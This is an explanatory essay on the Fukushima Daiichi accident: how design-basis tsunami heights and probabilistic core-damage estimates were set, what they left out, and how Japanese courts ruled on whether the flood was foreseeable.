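# Fukushima and the limits of design-basis assumptions in quantitative safety guarantees

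## Design bases, risk estimates and the conditions attached to them

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident was a triple reactor meltdown on the Pacific coast of Japan. It began on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore. The three of the plant's six reactors that were running shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the systems that remove this heat depend mainly on electricity. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency diesel generators started up. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami wave with a run-up of 14 or 15 metres came over seawalls designed for 5.5 metres and flooded the generators, their switchgear and many of the batteries. According to the 2015 report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), five of the six units lost all alternating current, cooling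 failed, the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted, and radioactive material escaped to the air and the sea. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had two kinds of assurance against such an accident. Engineers had designed the plant to survive a defined set of conditions, and analysts had estimated that each reactor would suffer severe core damage about once in a million years of operation. Both assurances depended on assumptions that did not hold when the tsunami struck.

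### The design basis

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of conditions that engineers decide in advance it must withstand, since no plant can be built to withstand everything. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short definition, *Design-basis phenomena*, covers earthquakes, hurricanes, floods and similar events that a facility must come through without losing the equipment that protects public health. The US legal definition, reproduced in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), is more general and refers to values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design". Someone has to choose each value, such as a maximum tsunami height, whether by following accepted practice or by analysing a postulated accident.

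Once the value is fixed, engineers show that the plant survives it through a deterministic analysis, which assumes the event happens and works out what follows, regardless of how likely the event is. The eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, part of the US federal rules for new reactors, lays out the steps. Designers select accidents that would breach the safety criteria if nothing stopped them, and follow each one from its start to a safe and stable end state. They may count only on equipment of the highest safety grade and on human actions that the rules cover. The analysis must be conservative, so that any error falls on the pessimistic side. For natural hazards, including tsunamis, the safety-grade equipment must keep working "up to the design-basis external hazard levels", but this requirement does not cover anything above them.

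A plant can survive an event that exceeds its design basis. Fukushima Daiichi faced three challenges on the same afternoon. The loss of grid power was within the design basis, and the IAEA found that the units responded as their designers intended. The shaking exceeded the design assumptions, but there was no indication that it affected the main safety features, a result of the wide margins that Japanese practice had left for earthquakes. The flood also exceeded its assumed level, and the design had no comparable margin for it. A deterministic demonstration would have looked equally sound for the shaking and the flood, since it does not examine what happens beyond the chosen value.

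### Three questions and a sum

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways an accident could happen and estimate how likely each one is. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC publication written partly to answer critics after Fukushima, trace the approach to a proposal that Farmer made in 1967. Farmer wanted to consider a wide spectrum of accidents instead of sorting them into "credible" and "incredible" ones, as a design basis more or less does. The standard design-basis accident was the break of a large coolant pipe. The first comprehensive PRA, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, found that a small break, though less severe, could contribute more to the risk.

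Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the method its standard definition. A risk analysis has three questions to settle: which accidents could happen, how probable each of them is, and how much damage each would do. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

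Kaplan and Garrick preferred to express risk as a curve that shows the probability of damage at or above each level, or better, as a family of curves that also shows how unsure the analyst is. They rejected the common formula of "probability times consequence" because it gives the same result for a one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, which few people would regard as the same risk. Their definition has lasted, and Paté-Cornell (2025) still characterises risk by computing the probability and consequences of failure scenarios.

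Nuclear risk analyses often stop before estimating deaths and injuries. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) distinguishes three levels of PRA. Level 1 ends at damage to the core, Level 2 continues to radioactive releases, and Level 3 continues to injuries, deaths and economic losses. The main result of Level 1 is the core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that uncover and overheat enough of the fuel to endanger the public if its contents escaped.

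An event tree with five branches shows how analysts arrive at the figure. Suppose, for illustration, a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average. The diesel generators then fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and if they do, the crew fails to restore power in time in 1 case out of 10. If the diesels run, the main cooling pumps may still fail, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a backup injection system then fails in 1 case out of 10.

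| What follows the loss of grid power | Core | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Diesels run, main pumps run | Safe | about 5 × 10⁻² |
| Diesels run, main pumps fail, backup works | Safe | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Diesels run, main pumps fail, backup fails | Damaged | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Diesels fail, crew restores power in time | Safe | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Diesels fail, crew does not restore power in time | Damaged | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

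Each frequency is the starting frequency multiplied by the probabilities along the branch. The core damage frequency is the sum for the two branches that end in damage, 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or about once in 180,000 years. Real PRAs add up thousands to millions of such sequences. To convert a frequency λ into the probability of at least one accident in T years, analysts use 1 − e^(−λT), which is close to λT when λT is small. The imaginary plant has about a 1 in 4,500 chance of core damage over 40 years.

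As Siu and colleagues set out, the arithmetic assumes that the plant and its surroundings stay as they are, that one event does not change the chance of a later one, and that the model captures every important dependency between failures. Where these assumptions fail, the equations no longer apply. For example, multiplying 0.05 by 1 in 1,000 is valid if the storm that brings down the power lines does not affect the diesels, but it violates the last assumption if one cause disables both.

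### Scenarios that are not on the list

Adding one line to the example changes the total sharply. Once in 10,000 years, on average, a flood reaches the plant and disables the diesels, batteries and pumps together, making core damage practically certain. The total rises from 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.06 × 10⁻⁴, roughly nineteen times the original. The original five branches were correct, so rechecking them would not have revealed the missing flood. Even when every entry is correct, the sum of an incomplete list is only a lower bound on the true total, though it is easily mistaken for the total. The National Research Council adds a small "c", for "complete", to its notation for the set of triplets to indicate that the set must include all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones.

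Early critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued that no finite analysis can cover the infinite list of possible scenarios, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since a risk analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a category, "other", for all scenarios not yet on the list, and estimating its frequency from the evidence, as with any other category. The evidence always includes the fact that no such scenario has happened so far, since it would otherwise already be on the list.

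The repair usefully makes the gap explicit, but the evidence behind it is thin. US plants had accumulated about 3,840 reactor-years of operation when Siu and colleagues wrote. By the formula above, an unlisted scenario with a true frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year would have had a 68 percent chance of not occurring in that time. For a scenario a hundred times rarer, the chance is 99.6 percent. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish the two frequencies, and the estimate depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. Pooling the experience of many plants helps only a little, because uneventful years at an inland site provide no evidence about tsunamis on a coast. The count is also somewhat circular, because analysts move each surprise out of "other" once it has happened. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, for example, they developed detailed fire models and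 added fires to their lists. The tally for "other" then goes back to zero, however large the category really is.

Siu and colleagues describe three kinds of uncertainty in the results of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Parameter uncertainty concerns inputs such as a pump's failure rate, and standard tools carry it through to the final figure. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model that produced a probability is right, and analysts usually explore it by changing assumptions and seeing how the result changes. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysis includes every scenario that matters, and analysts typically do not quantify it. The published error bars on a core damage frequency often span a factor of ten or more, even though they mostly reflect parameter uncertainty.

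Completeness uncertainty has two sources that call for different remedies. Some scenarios are missing from a study because nobody has thought of them, and others because the analysts or the regulator excluded them from its scope. Tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi belonged to the second group. Everyone involved knew about tsunamis, but Japanese PRAs before 2011 covered failures that start inside the plant and, as the National Research Council notes, left out external events.

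### The benchmark of one in ten thousand

Regulators most often compare a core damage frequency with 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one accident in 10,000 years of operation. A technical volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* calls this figure the agency's "target" for existing plants, which is weaker than a legal limit. The IAEA's safety standards do not bind its member states by default, and Japan used rules adapted to its own situation.

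Under the US NRC's safety goals, the risk that people living near a plant will die of cancer because of its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. A similar goal covers prompt deaths from accidents. Core damage frequency is easier to compute than the cancer risk, so it serves as a surrogate for the cancer goal. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of this frequency for 61 US reactors and found a range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, with a median near 5 × 10⁻⁵. Across the whole US fleet, and assuming that nothing changes, this implies about a 5 percent chance per decade of a core damage accident. Siu and colleagues also stress that the NRC weighs the number together with compliance with existing rules, safety margins and defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection.

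Comparing a risk estimate with the target assumes that both cover the same hazards. In the worked example, the plant's estimated risk is about a twentieth of the target without the flood and slightly above it with the flood. An estimate that includes only internal failures can therefore fall well below the target even if the plant's main danger comes from the sea.

### Survival, rarity and safety

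People discussing nuclear risk can easily confuse the statements "the plant survives X", "X is rarer than *p* per year" and "the plant is safe".

A claim that a plant will survive a given hazard is about engineering, and it can remain true through a disaster. The first tsunami wave at Fukushima Daiichi reached 4 or 5 metres, and the seawalls held it back as their designers had said they would.

"X is rarer than *p* per year" is a claim about nature, and its truth does not depend on whether the plant has a seawall. The IAEA warns that even comprehensive records cover short periods and leave large uncertainties in predicting natural hazards, so the claim is hard to support when *p* is small. If the plant does withstand every flood up to a certain height, and higher floods are rarer than *p* per year, then floods cause accidents less often than *p* per year. This limit does not cover accidents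 caused by earthquakes, fires or operator errors.

The claim that the plant is safe requires the rest of the list and also a judgement that cannot be calculated. Siu and colleagues consider an activity safe when people judge its risks to be acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick went further and held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits.

A guarantee of safety, whether deterministic or probabilistic, is therefore a conditional statement. Under a deterministic guarantee, the cores stay cool if the wave is no higher than the design height and the equipment performs as specified. Under a probabilistic one, core damage is rarer than *p* if the list of scenarios is complete, the estimated frequencies are right and the plant matches the model. Such a guarantee can fail because the conclusion does not follow from the conditions, an error that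 a careful reviewer can catch on paper. It can also fail because the conditions do not hold in the world, which a reviewer cannot discover by checking the reasoning. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI have the same structure, since a proof would hold relative to a mathematical model of the world.

Someone has to keep checking the conditions attached to a design basis or risk estimate for as long as the plant runs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses monitoring and inspection programmes to ensure that the assumptions in a probabilistic risk assessment remain appropriate. The IAEA found that, before the accident, Japanese regulations did not require operators to reassess external hazards during a plant's lifetime, and that nobody had done so systematically at Fukushima Daiichi.

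## How the tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi was set

After Fukushima Daiichi opened, TEPCO twice raised its estimate of the highest tsunami wave there, from 3.1 metres in the original permits to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. In 2008 it also calculated waves of up to 10.2 metres at the shore, but it did not adopt them as a basis for design. The main wave of 11 March 2011 was about 13 metres high.

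### What the heights measure

Accounts of the accident often mix several kinds of height. Wave height is the level of the sea at the shoreline. Flooding height is the level the water reaches on land, which can be metres higher because moving water climbs slopes and piles up against obstacles. Flood depth is the distance from the ground to the water surface. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) consider flood depth at the plant's elevation the best measure for design, but it is hard to calculate because small features of the terrain affect it.

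Engineers measured heights at the plant from a reference level at the port of Onahama, to the south. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) puts the ground at 10 metres around Units 1 to 4 and at 13 metres around Units 5 and 6. The pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood at 4 metres. The seawall also reached 4 metres, and the harbour breakwater reached 5.5 metres.

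The seawall mainly sheltered the harbour from storm waves, and it had openings to the sea. The height of the ground under the reactors protected them from the design tsunami. This was normal in Japan, according to the Supreme Court of Japan (2022) in its judgment on the state's liability for the accident. Operators placed reactors above the highest tsunami they assumed, and the remedy was a seawall if a later estimate was higher than the site.

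### A wave from Chile

TEPCO received construction permits for Fukushima Daiichi's six units between 1966 and 1972. Designers at the time commonly assumed that the largest tsunami on record was the largest to expect. TEPCO set the height for the plant at 3.122 metres, based on the tsunami of May 1960, which a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile had sent across the Pacific. The National Research Council remarks that millimetres have no significance for a tsunami, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu regard such precision as a sign of false confidence.

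The earthquake in Chile was the largest ever recorded by instruments, but it happened on the other side of the Pacific. Earthquakes close to Japan had produced far higher waves on the Sanriku coast, north of the plant. The Meiji Sanriku tsunami of 1896 reached 38 metres in places and killed 22,000 people, and another in 1933 reached 29 metres. Neither had left a comparable record at the plant's site.

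The low estimate of 3.1 metres made it acceptable to lower the site. TEPCO cut the natural bluff down from about 30 metres to 10 metres, which made it easier to bring in equipment by sea and to pump up seawater. It also put the foundations closer to bedrock, which reduces shaking. The reactors still stood almost 7 metres above the design tsunami height, but that margin was comfortable only if the largest possible tsunami was not much higher than 3.1 metres.

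### The civil engineers' method

Japan's safety guideline required designers to consider tsunamis but gave no method for calculating them. In February 2002, a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard procedure, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). The subcommittee's members included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies. The procedure replaced a single recorded height with computer simulations of many possible earthquakes. It later became the foundation of the tsunami chapter in the electricity industry's design guidelines, according to an appendix by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2016).

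Engineers first test the simulation against historical tsunamis. They choose the ones that most affected the site, model the earthquakes that caused them, and compare the simulated heights with those recorded along the coast. The average ratio of the two must be between 0.95 and 1.05, and a second index limits the scatter.

They then set up a "standard fault model" for each area of sea where a tsunami could start. A fault is a surface along which rock slips in an earthquake, and the model simplifies it to a flat rectangle that slips by the same amount everywhere. Nine numbers describe the rectangle: two for its position on the map, one each for its depth, length, width and amount of slip, and three for its angles. The simulation works out how the slip deforms the seabed, gives the sea surface the same shape, and follows the resulting wave to the plant. The size of the earthquake follows from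 the rectangle:

M₀ = μLWD

log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 M_w + 9.1

Here L, W and D are the length, width and slip, and μ is the stiffness of the rock. M₀ is the seismic moment in newton-metres, and M_w is the moment magnitude, which was 9.0 for the 2011 earthquake. One extra unit of magnitude multiplies the seismic moment by 10^1.5, or about 32.

Nobody knows exactly where or how the next fault will slip, so the engineers run the simulation many times in a process called a parametric study. They shift the rectangle's position, depth and angles within a reasonable range, for example one standard deviation of the values seen in past earthquakes. They vary the factors with the largest effect first, then take the worst case so far and vary the remaining factors. They select the highest wave at the site and add the average high tide. Finally, the result must exceed every recorded or calculated historical tsunami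 at the site. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers reported that design heights were on average twice the historical heights.

### The record as an upper limit

Engineers assume that future earthquakes will resemble recorded ones when they choose the standard fault model. For each area of sea, the largest earthquake they consider is about as large as the largest recorded there. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers acknowledged that its method did not treat uncertainty about magnitude directly, and relied on varying the other parameters to cover it. The parametric study therefore dealt thoroughly with parameter uncertainty but did much less to address model uncertainty, in this case whether an earthquake larger than any recorded in the area could occur.

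According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, TEPCO based its scenarios for the plant on earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5. By the formula above, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake has about 180 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. Moving or tilting the rectangle cannot make up a difference that large.

The method also limited where earthquakes could start. It divided the sea off eastern Japan into zones, each with its own historical earthquake. The Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan, had no record of a large earthquake off Fukushima, so the calculation placed no tsunami source there, in effect treating one as impossible. The government's 2009 earthquake hazard map also used zones, and the National Research Council points out that it did not allow for a rupture crossing from one into another. In 2011 the fault broke across several zones, over an area about 450 kilometres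 long and 200 kilometres wide.

The historical record may also have understated the size of earlier earthquakes, because older magnitude scales level off for very large ones. The 2011 earthquake measured only 8.2 on the older surface-wave scale. The final check could not reveal such errors because it relied on the same historical record as the choice of earthquakes. A design height twice the historical one is a real margin over known tsunamis, but the protection it gives depends on how many large tsunamis the record had missed.

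In a later edition, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), the Japan Society of Civil Engineers explained that it had used the largest recorded tsunami as its benchmark because the science was still developing. It had expected users to incorporate new knowledge as it appeared. The society conceded that the 2011 tsunami showed that tsunamis could be larger than anyone had known.

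For Fukushima Daiichi, the 2002 method gave a tsunami height of 5.7 metres, which was above the pumps but well below the reactors. TEPCO raised the pumps. In 2007 two prefectures assumed heights of 4.7 and about 5 metres in their disaster plans, and TEPCO took no further action because its own figure was higher. In 2009 it repeated the calculation with newer data on the seabed and tides, obtained 6.1 metres and raised the pumps again. An internal study that TEPCO presented in November 2010 again gave 5.7 metres, consisting of a 4.4-metre tsunami and 1.3 metres of tide. Synolakis and Kânoğlu criticise the study for considering only earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 and for using a 20-metre simulation grid, which was too coarse to represent the breakwater in front of the plant properly.

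### The trial calculations of 2008

In July 2002, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body set up after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, published a long-term forecast for the Japan Trench that gave a competing view of the sea off Fukushima. It concerned "tsunami earthquakes", in which the fault slips slowly, so people feel little shaking but the tsunami is large. The forecasters counted three since the 17th century, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. The plate descends at a similar angle and depth along the whole trench, so they treated the trench as one zone and concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen anywhere in it, including off Fukushima.

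The forecast put the chance of such an earthquake at around 20 percent in 30 years and 30 percent in 50, with a tsunami magnitude, which rates an earthquake by the waves it produces, of about 8.2. These percentages match a rate of three events in about 400 years, or one every 133 years, for which the formula 1 − e^(−T/133), with T in years, gives 20 percent and 31 percent. The forecast percentages apply to the whole zone, so the chance for the stretch off Fukushima alone was smaller. Three events are also little evidence for estimating a rate. In 2003 the body's own earthquake committee graded the reliability of both the location and the probability as C, or "slightly low".

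The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked TEPCO about the forecast within weeks, in an exchange that Mamoru Miura, one of the judges in the 2022 case, recounts in his dissent. TEPCO replied that there was no historical record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and the agency told it to find out what the forecast was based on. TEPCO consulted a member of the forecasting subcommittee who had objected to the conclusion. TEPCO then told the agency that the civil engineers' method did not allow for such an earthquake there, and that it would treat the question probabilistically. The agency accepted this, and the probabilistic approach led to a trial study in 2006.

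New seismic guidelines in 2006 required plants to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during their operation, even an extremely rare one. The agency ordered operators to recheck existing plants, and TEPCO asked an affiliated company to calculate what the 2002 forecast would mean for Fukushima Daiichi. The analysts kept the civil engineers' procedure, including its parametric study, but changed the tsunami source, placing the fault model of the 1896 earthquake along the trench off Fukushima and further south.

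The results reached TEPCO around April 2008. The calculated waves were 8.4 to 10.2 metres high at the shore, compared with 5.7 metres in the 2002 estimate. Water would rise to 15.7 metres on land at the south-eastern edge of the site and flood the ground near Unit 4 to a depth of about 2.6 metres. The 15.7-metre figure came from TEPCO's 2008 calculation, which was separate from the 2002 earthquake forecast. News reports sometimes attribute the flooding height to that forecast, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) does with a figure of 15.6 metres.

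TEPCO made another trial calculation that year, based on the Jogan tsunami, which flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, in 869 and left layers of sand that geologists can still find. A 2001 study of such deposits suggested that tsunamis of this scale recur every 800 to 1,100 years. In 2008 the seismologist Satake and colleagues produced models of the earthquake that caused the Jogan tsunami, and TEPCO used them to calculate waves of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. These heights are slightly below the ground level at Units 1 to 4, but more than twice the height at which the pumps had originally stood.

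TEPCO adopted neither result. It asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the earthquake sources, a study that it expected to last until about 2012, and it commissioned its own survey of tsunami deposits. Its staff later gave the National Research Council the following reasons:

- There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima.
- Neither the civil engineers nor government agencies believed that a large tsunami source existed there.
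- Nobody had yet established the source of the Jogan tsunami, and doing so required more surveys of deposits.

The absence of a record was a weak reason to reject the 2002 forecast, because the forecasters knew about the gap and had explained why they made the forecast despite it. TEPCO was partly right about official opinion. A government body had issued the forecast, but in 2006 a committee of the Central Disaster Management Council, another government body, left earthquakes off Fukushima out of its planning because no one had confirmed that they recur. The uncertainty about Jogan was also real. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline from after the accident, notes that Satake's published paper called for more surveys. But that uncertainty meant the source could be larger than modelled as well as smaller.

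The survey found deposits north of the plant, at elevations of up to 4 metres, and none to the south. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a Japanese seismologist's explanation that the site itself lacked evidence because a high cliff had stood there. TEPCO had cut down that cliff to build the plant.

### What arrived

| Date | Basis | Wave height at the shore | Flooding height on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m | – |
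| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m | – |
| 2007 | Prefectural disaster plans | 4.7–5.0 m | – |
| 2008 | Trial calculation, government forecast | 8.4–10.2 m | 13.7–15.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation, Jogan models | 8.7–9.2 m | – |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method, new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | – |
| March 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 m | up to 15.5 m |

The highest flooding in the 2008 calculation, 15.7 metres, is almost exactly what the plant experienced, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. In the calculation, the water exceeded 10 metres at the south-eastern edge of the site but stayed below ground level along the eastern front, where Units 1 to 4 face the sea. The real tsunami came over both sides and covered almost the whole area around these units, up to 5.5 metres deep. The earthquake that caused it had a tsunami magnitude of 9.1, compared with 8.2 in the forecast,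 and released more than 20 times the energy.

The calculation still correctly showed that a tsunami could flood the ground on which the reactors stood, a possibility the official design height excluded. The emergency generators and their switchgear were on the ground floors and in the basements.

### Whether the accident was foreseeable

Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that the accident was preventable and that the warning signs went back decades. They reject the claim that nobody had documented the Jogan event before 2001, because a standard catalogue of Pacific tsunamis from 1974 lists it with an estimated magnitude of 8.6 and cites 19 earlier studies of it. The seismologist Ando had also shown, in widely cited work on a trench off southern Japan, that the last large earthquake on a plate boundary need not be the largest possible. They say good practice was to assume that the largest known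 event could occur anywhere along a given coast. They also find it inexplicable that nuclear plants so close together had different design earthquakes.

More evidence came after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. According to the National Research Council, studies published in 2007 and 2008 suggested that a magnitude 9 earthquake could occur wherever one plate slides beneath another. Japanese disaster planners do not appear to have taken these studies into account.

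Synolakis and Kânoğlu's standard would probably not have led TEPCO to predict a wave as high as the one in 2011. They argue that the design earthquake should have been at least magnitude 8.2, about the size in the government forecast, but the calculation from that forecast gave waves at the shore some 3 metres lower than the real ones. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that TEPCO should have expected a flood at the site than for the claim that it should have expected one as large as the 2011 flood. Whether the accident was preventable then depends on how far protection against a smaller flood would have helped against the larger one.

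The National Research Council is more cautious, and its committee was not asked to judge TEPCO's preparations. It credits the company with acting on earlier tsunami estimates and on new earthquake data. After a 2007 earthquake near another of its plants, for example, TEPCO built a shock-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi. The committee found it "puzzling" that TEPCO did not respond to the 2008 results with the same urgency. It lists less disruptive steps than rebuilding the harbour front, such as sealing building entrances, raising generators and batteries, or placing spare equipment on higher ground. The committee says these might not have stopped the flooding but could have reduced the damage and given operators more time.

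The case for TEPCO is that it followed its profession's accepted method, and that the forecast it set aside was contested and had a low reliability grade. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno of the Supreme Court of Japan also warned against judging the past by later knowledge. He compared the accident to a medical one in which investigators later find that a device no hospital used at the time would have saved the patient. In his view, no expert had seriously proposed before 2011 that a plant needed more than a seawall against an assumed tsunami. Kanno still found it hard not to feel that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" in examining the forecast.

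TEPCO's work at Fukushima Daini, its other plant on the same coast, weakens his argument about accepted practice. The company had responded to the 2002 estimate by making parts of the buildings there watertight. Watertight doors may not have counted as sufficient protection on their own, but TEPCO had already used them.

### The rulings

Japanese courts have considered the same forecast and 2008 calculation in several kinds of case and reached conflicting conclusions. In one of the cases that evacuees brought against TEPCO and the state, a Fukushima court ruled that both should have been able to foresee a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres from the 2002 forecast, according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017). The Sendai High Court agreed in 2020 that the responsible minister could, by the end of 2002, have foreseen a tsunami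 higher than the site.

On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan overturned the Sendai ruling by three votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. It concluded that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the forecast, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall to match the 2008 calculation, strongest on the south-eastern side. The actual tsunami was larger and also came from the east, so the wall would probably not have kept it out, and a similar accident might well have followed. The majority therefore held that the state's inaction could not count as the cause of the accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the decision covered four lawsuits by some 3,700 people and left TEPCO alone liable for about 1.4 billion yen. *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*, published by the Citizens'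 Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, criticises the court for avoiding a clear judgment on foreseeability.

Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the majority, also considered the reverse case, in which the earthquake was only as large as forecast. The flood would probably still have disabled the emergency generators of every unit except Unit 6. But the shaking would have been too weak to cut the grid connection, so most units would have kept outside power, and a serious accident would have been unlikely. Kusano was disturbed by how much of this depended on chance. Unit 4, the closest to the incoming water, had no fuel in its reactor that day, and Unit 3 was drawing its power through Unit 2.

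In his dissent, Miura rejected the claim that TEPCO would have built only a wall. The 2008 calculation had uncertainties and also showed waves of around 10 metres near the eastern front, so a wall with a proper safety margin would have covered that side too. The wall would also have taken years to build, and until then the reactors would have been running on a site that TEPCO expected to flood, with all their emergency power where a single flood could reach it. In Miura's view, this made watertight doors and sealed openings necessary, and TEPCO could have installed them well before 2011. He noted that the structures of the main buildings withstood the tsunami and that the water got in through entrances and other openings. He concluded that these measures would probably have prevented the accident.

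TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). The court considered the 2002 forecast scientifically reliable. It singled out the July 2008 decision by Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, to send the tsunami estimate to the civil engineers for review instead of starting work on protection. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) quotes the judges as calling this a "failure to take action".

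The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. As Nuclear Engineering International reported, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the forecast, but that the forecast did not justify rushing into construction. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*.

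In the only criminal trial, Muto, Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata faced charges of negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2019, and an appeal court upheld the acquittals. AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final in March 2025; Katsumata had died the year before. According to Newsday, the court held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of the size that struck.

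The rulings conflict partly because the cases involved different legal tests. The judges also disagreed about how reliable a forecast must be before a company has to spend money on it, and about what exactly someone had to foresee. A tsunami like the one in 2011 was much harder to predict than one that would surround the reactor buildings with seawater.

### Not knowing and not acting

Ignorance was part of the problem. Nobody at TEPCO, the regulator or the civil engineering society had modelled a magnitude 9 earthquake that broke several zones of the trench at once. Even the government forecast, the most pessimistic official assessment of that coast, assumed a source about 200 kilometres long and 50 kilometres wide, a ninth of the area that ruptured in 2011. The ignorance was widely shared but partly avoidable, because seismologists had published reasons to expect larger earthquakes.

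From April 2008, TEPCO had a calculation that put seawater around its reactor buildings, but it failed to act on it. It could reasonably doubt the estimate and ask for a review, but it could also have protected the plant in the meantime. Sealing doors or moving batteries would have cost far less than a new seawall. TEPCO also kept the regulator from assessing the estimate for itself. By Miura's account, the company ran the plant for about three years without reporting it, and TEPCO's timeline shows a briefing to the agency in March 2011, the month of the accident.

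If TEPCO had adopted the 2008 figure as the new design height and built a wall to match, the plant would still have depended on the sea staying within a calculated limit. The Supreme Court's majority was probably right that the 2011 tsunami would have flooded the plant anyway. TEPCO could also have responded with watertight rooms and generators on higher ground, which depend less on predicting the wave's height and direction correctly.

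## Core damage estimates before and after 2011

TEPCO did not include the flood it calculated in 2008 in its estimates of how often a reactor core would be damaged. According to the National Research Council, the company's probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which list accident scenarios and add up their frequencies, gave a core damage frequency of about 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at full power and about 10⁻⁷ during most phases of a shutdown. The Council's committee got these figures from Japanese officials, engineers and academics in 2012, but could not check them because nobody had translated the PRAs for individual plants into English.

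TEPCO's periodic safety reviews of Fukushima Daiichi, whose results the IAEA compiled, contain even lower estimates for reactors at power:

| Unit | Date of review | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Part due to station blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2010 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | June 2001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | March 2006 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | March 2008 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

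A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power, from both the grid and the emergency generators. Four months before the accident, TEPCO estimated that Unit 1 would have core damage once in about 26 million years, and core damage from a station blackout once in 400 million years.

### What the figures covered

TEPCO's analysts counted only internal events, such as broken pipes, failed pumps and operators' mistakes. They left out earthquakes and tsunamis, as well as fires and floods that start inside the plant. They analysed each reactor separately, except for shared equipment.

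Japanese rules did not require more. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body, had set out the approach for internal events in a 1990s report, in which it already considered the risk from Japan's reactors sufficiently low. In 2003 the regulator let operators decide whether to carry out PRAs. It asked for earthquake PRAs in 2006, but TEPCO had not finished the one for Fukushima Daiichi by the time of the accident.

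Blackouts contributed little to the totals partly because the analysts assumed that grid power had a 95 percent chance of returning within 30 minutes and that a reactor without power could draw it from a neighboring reactor.

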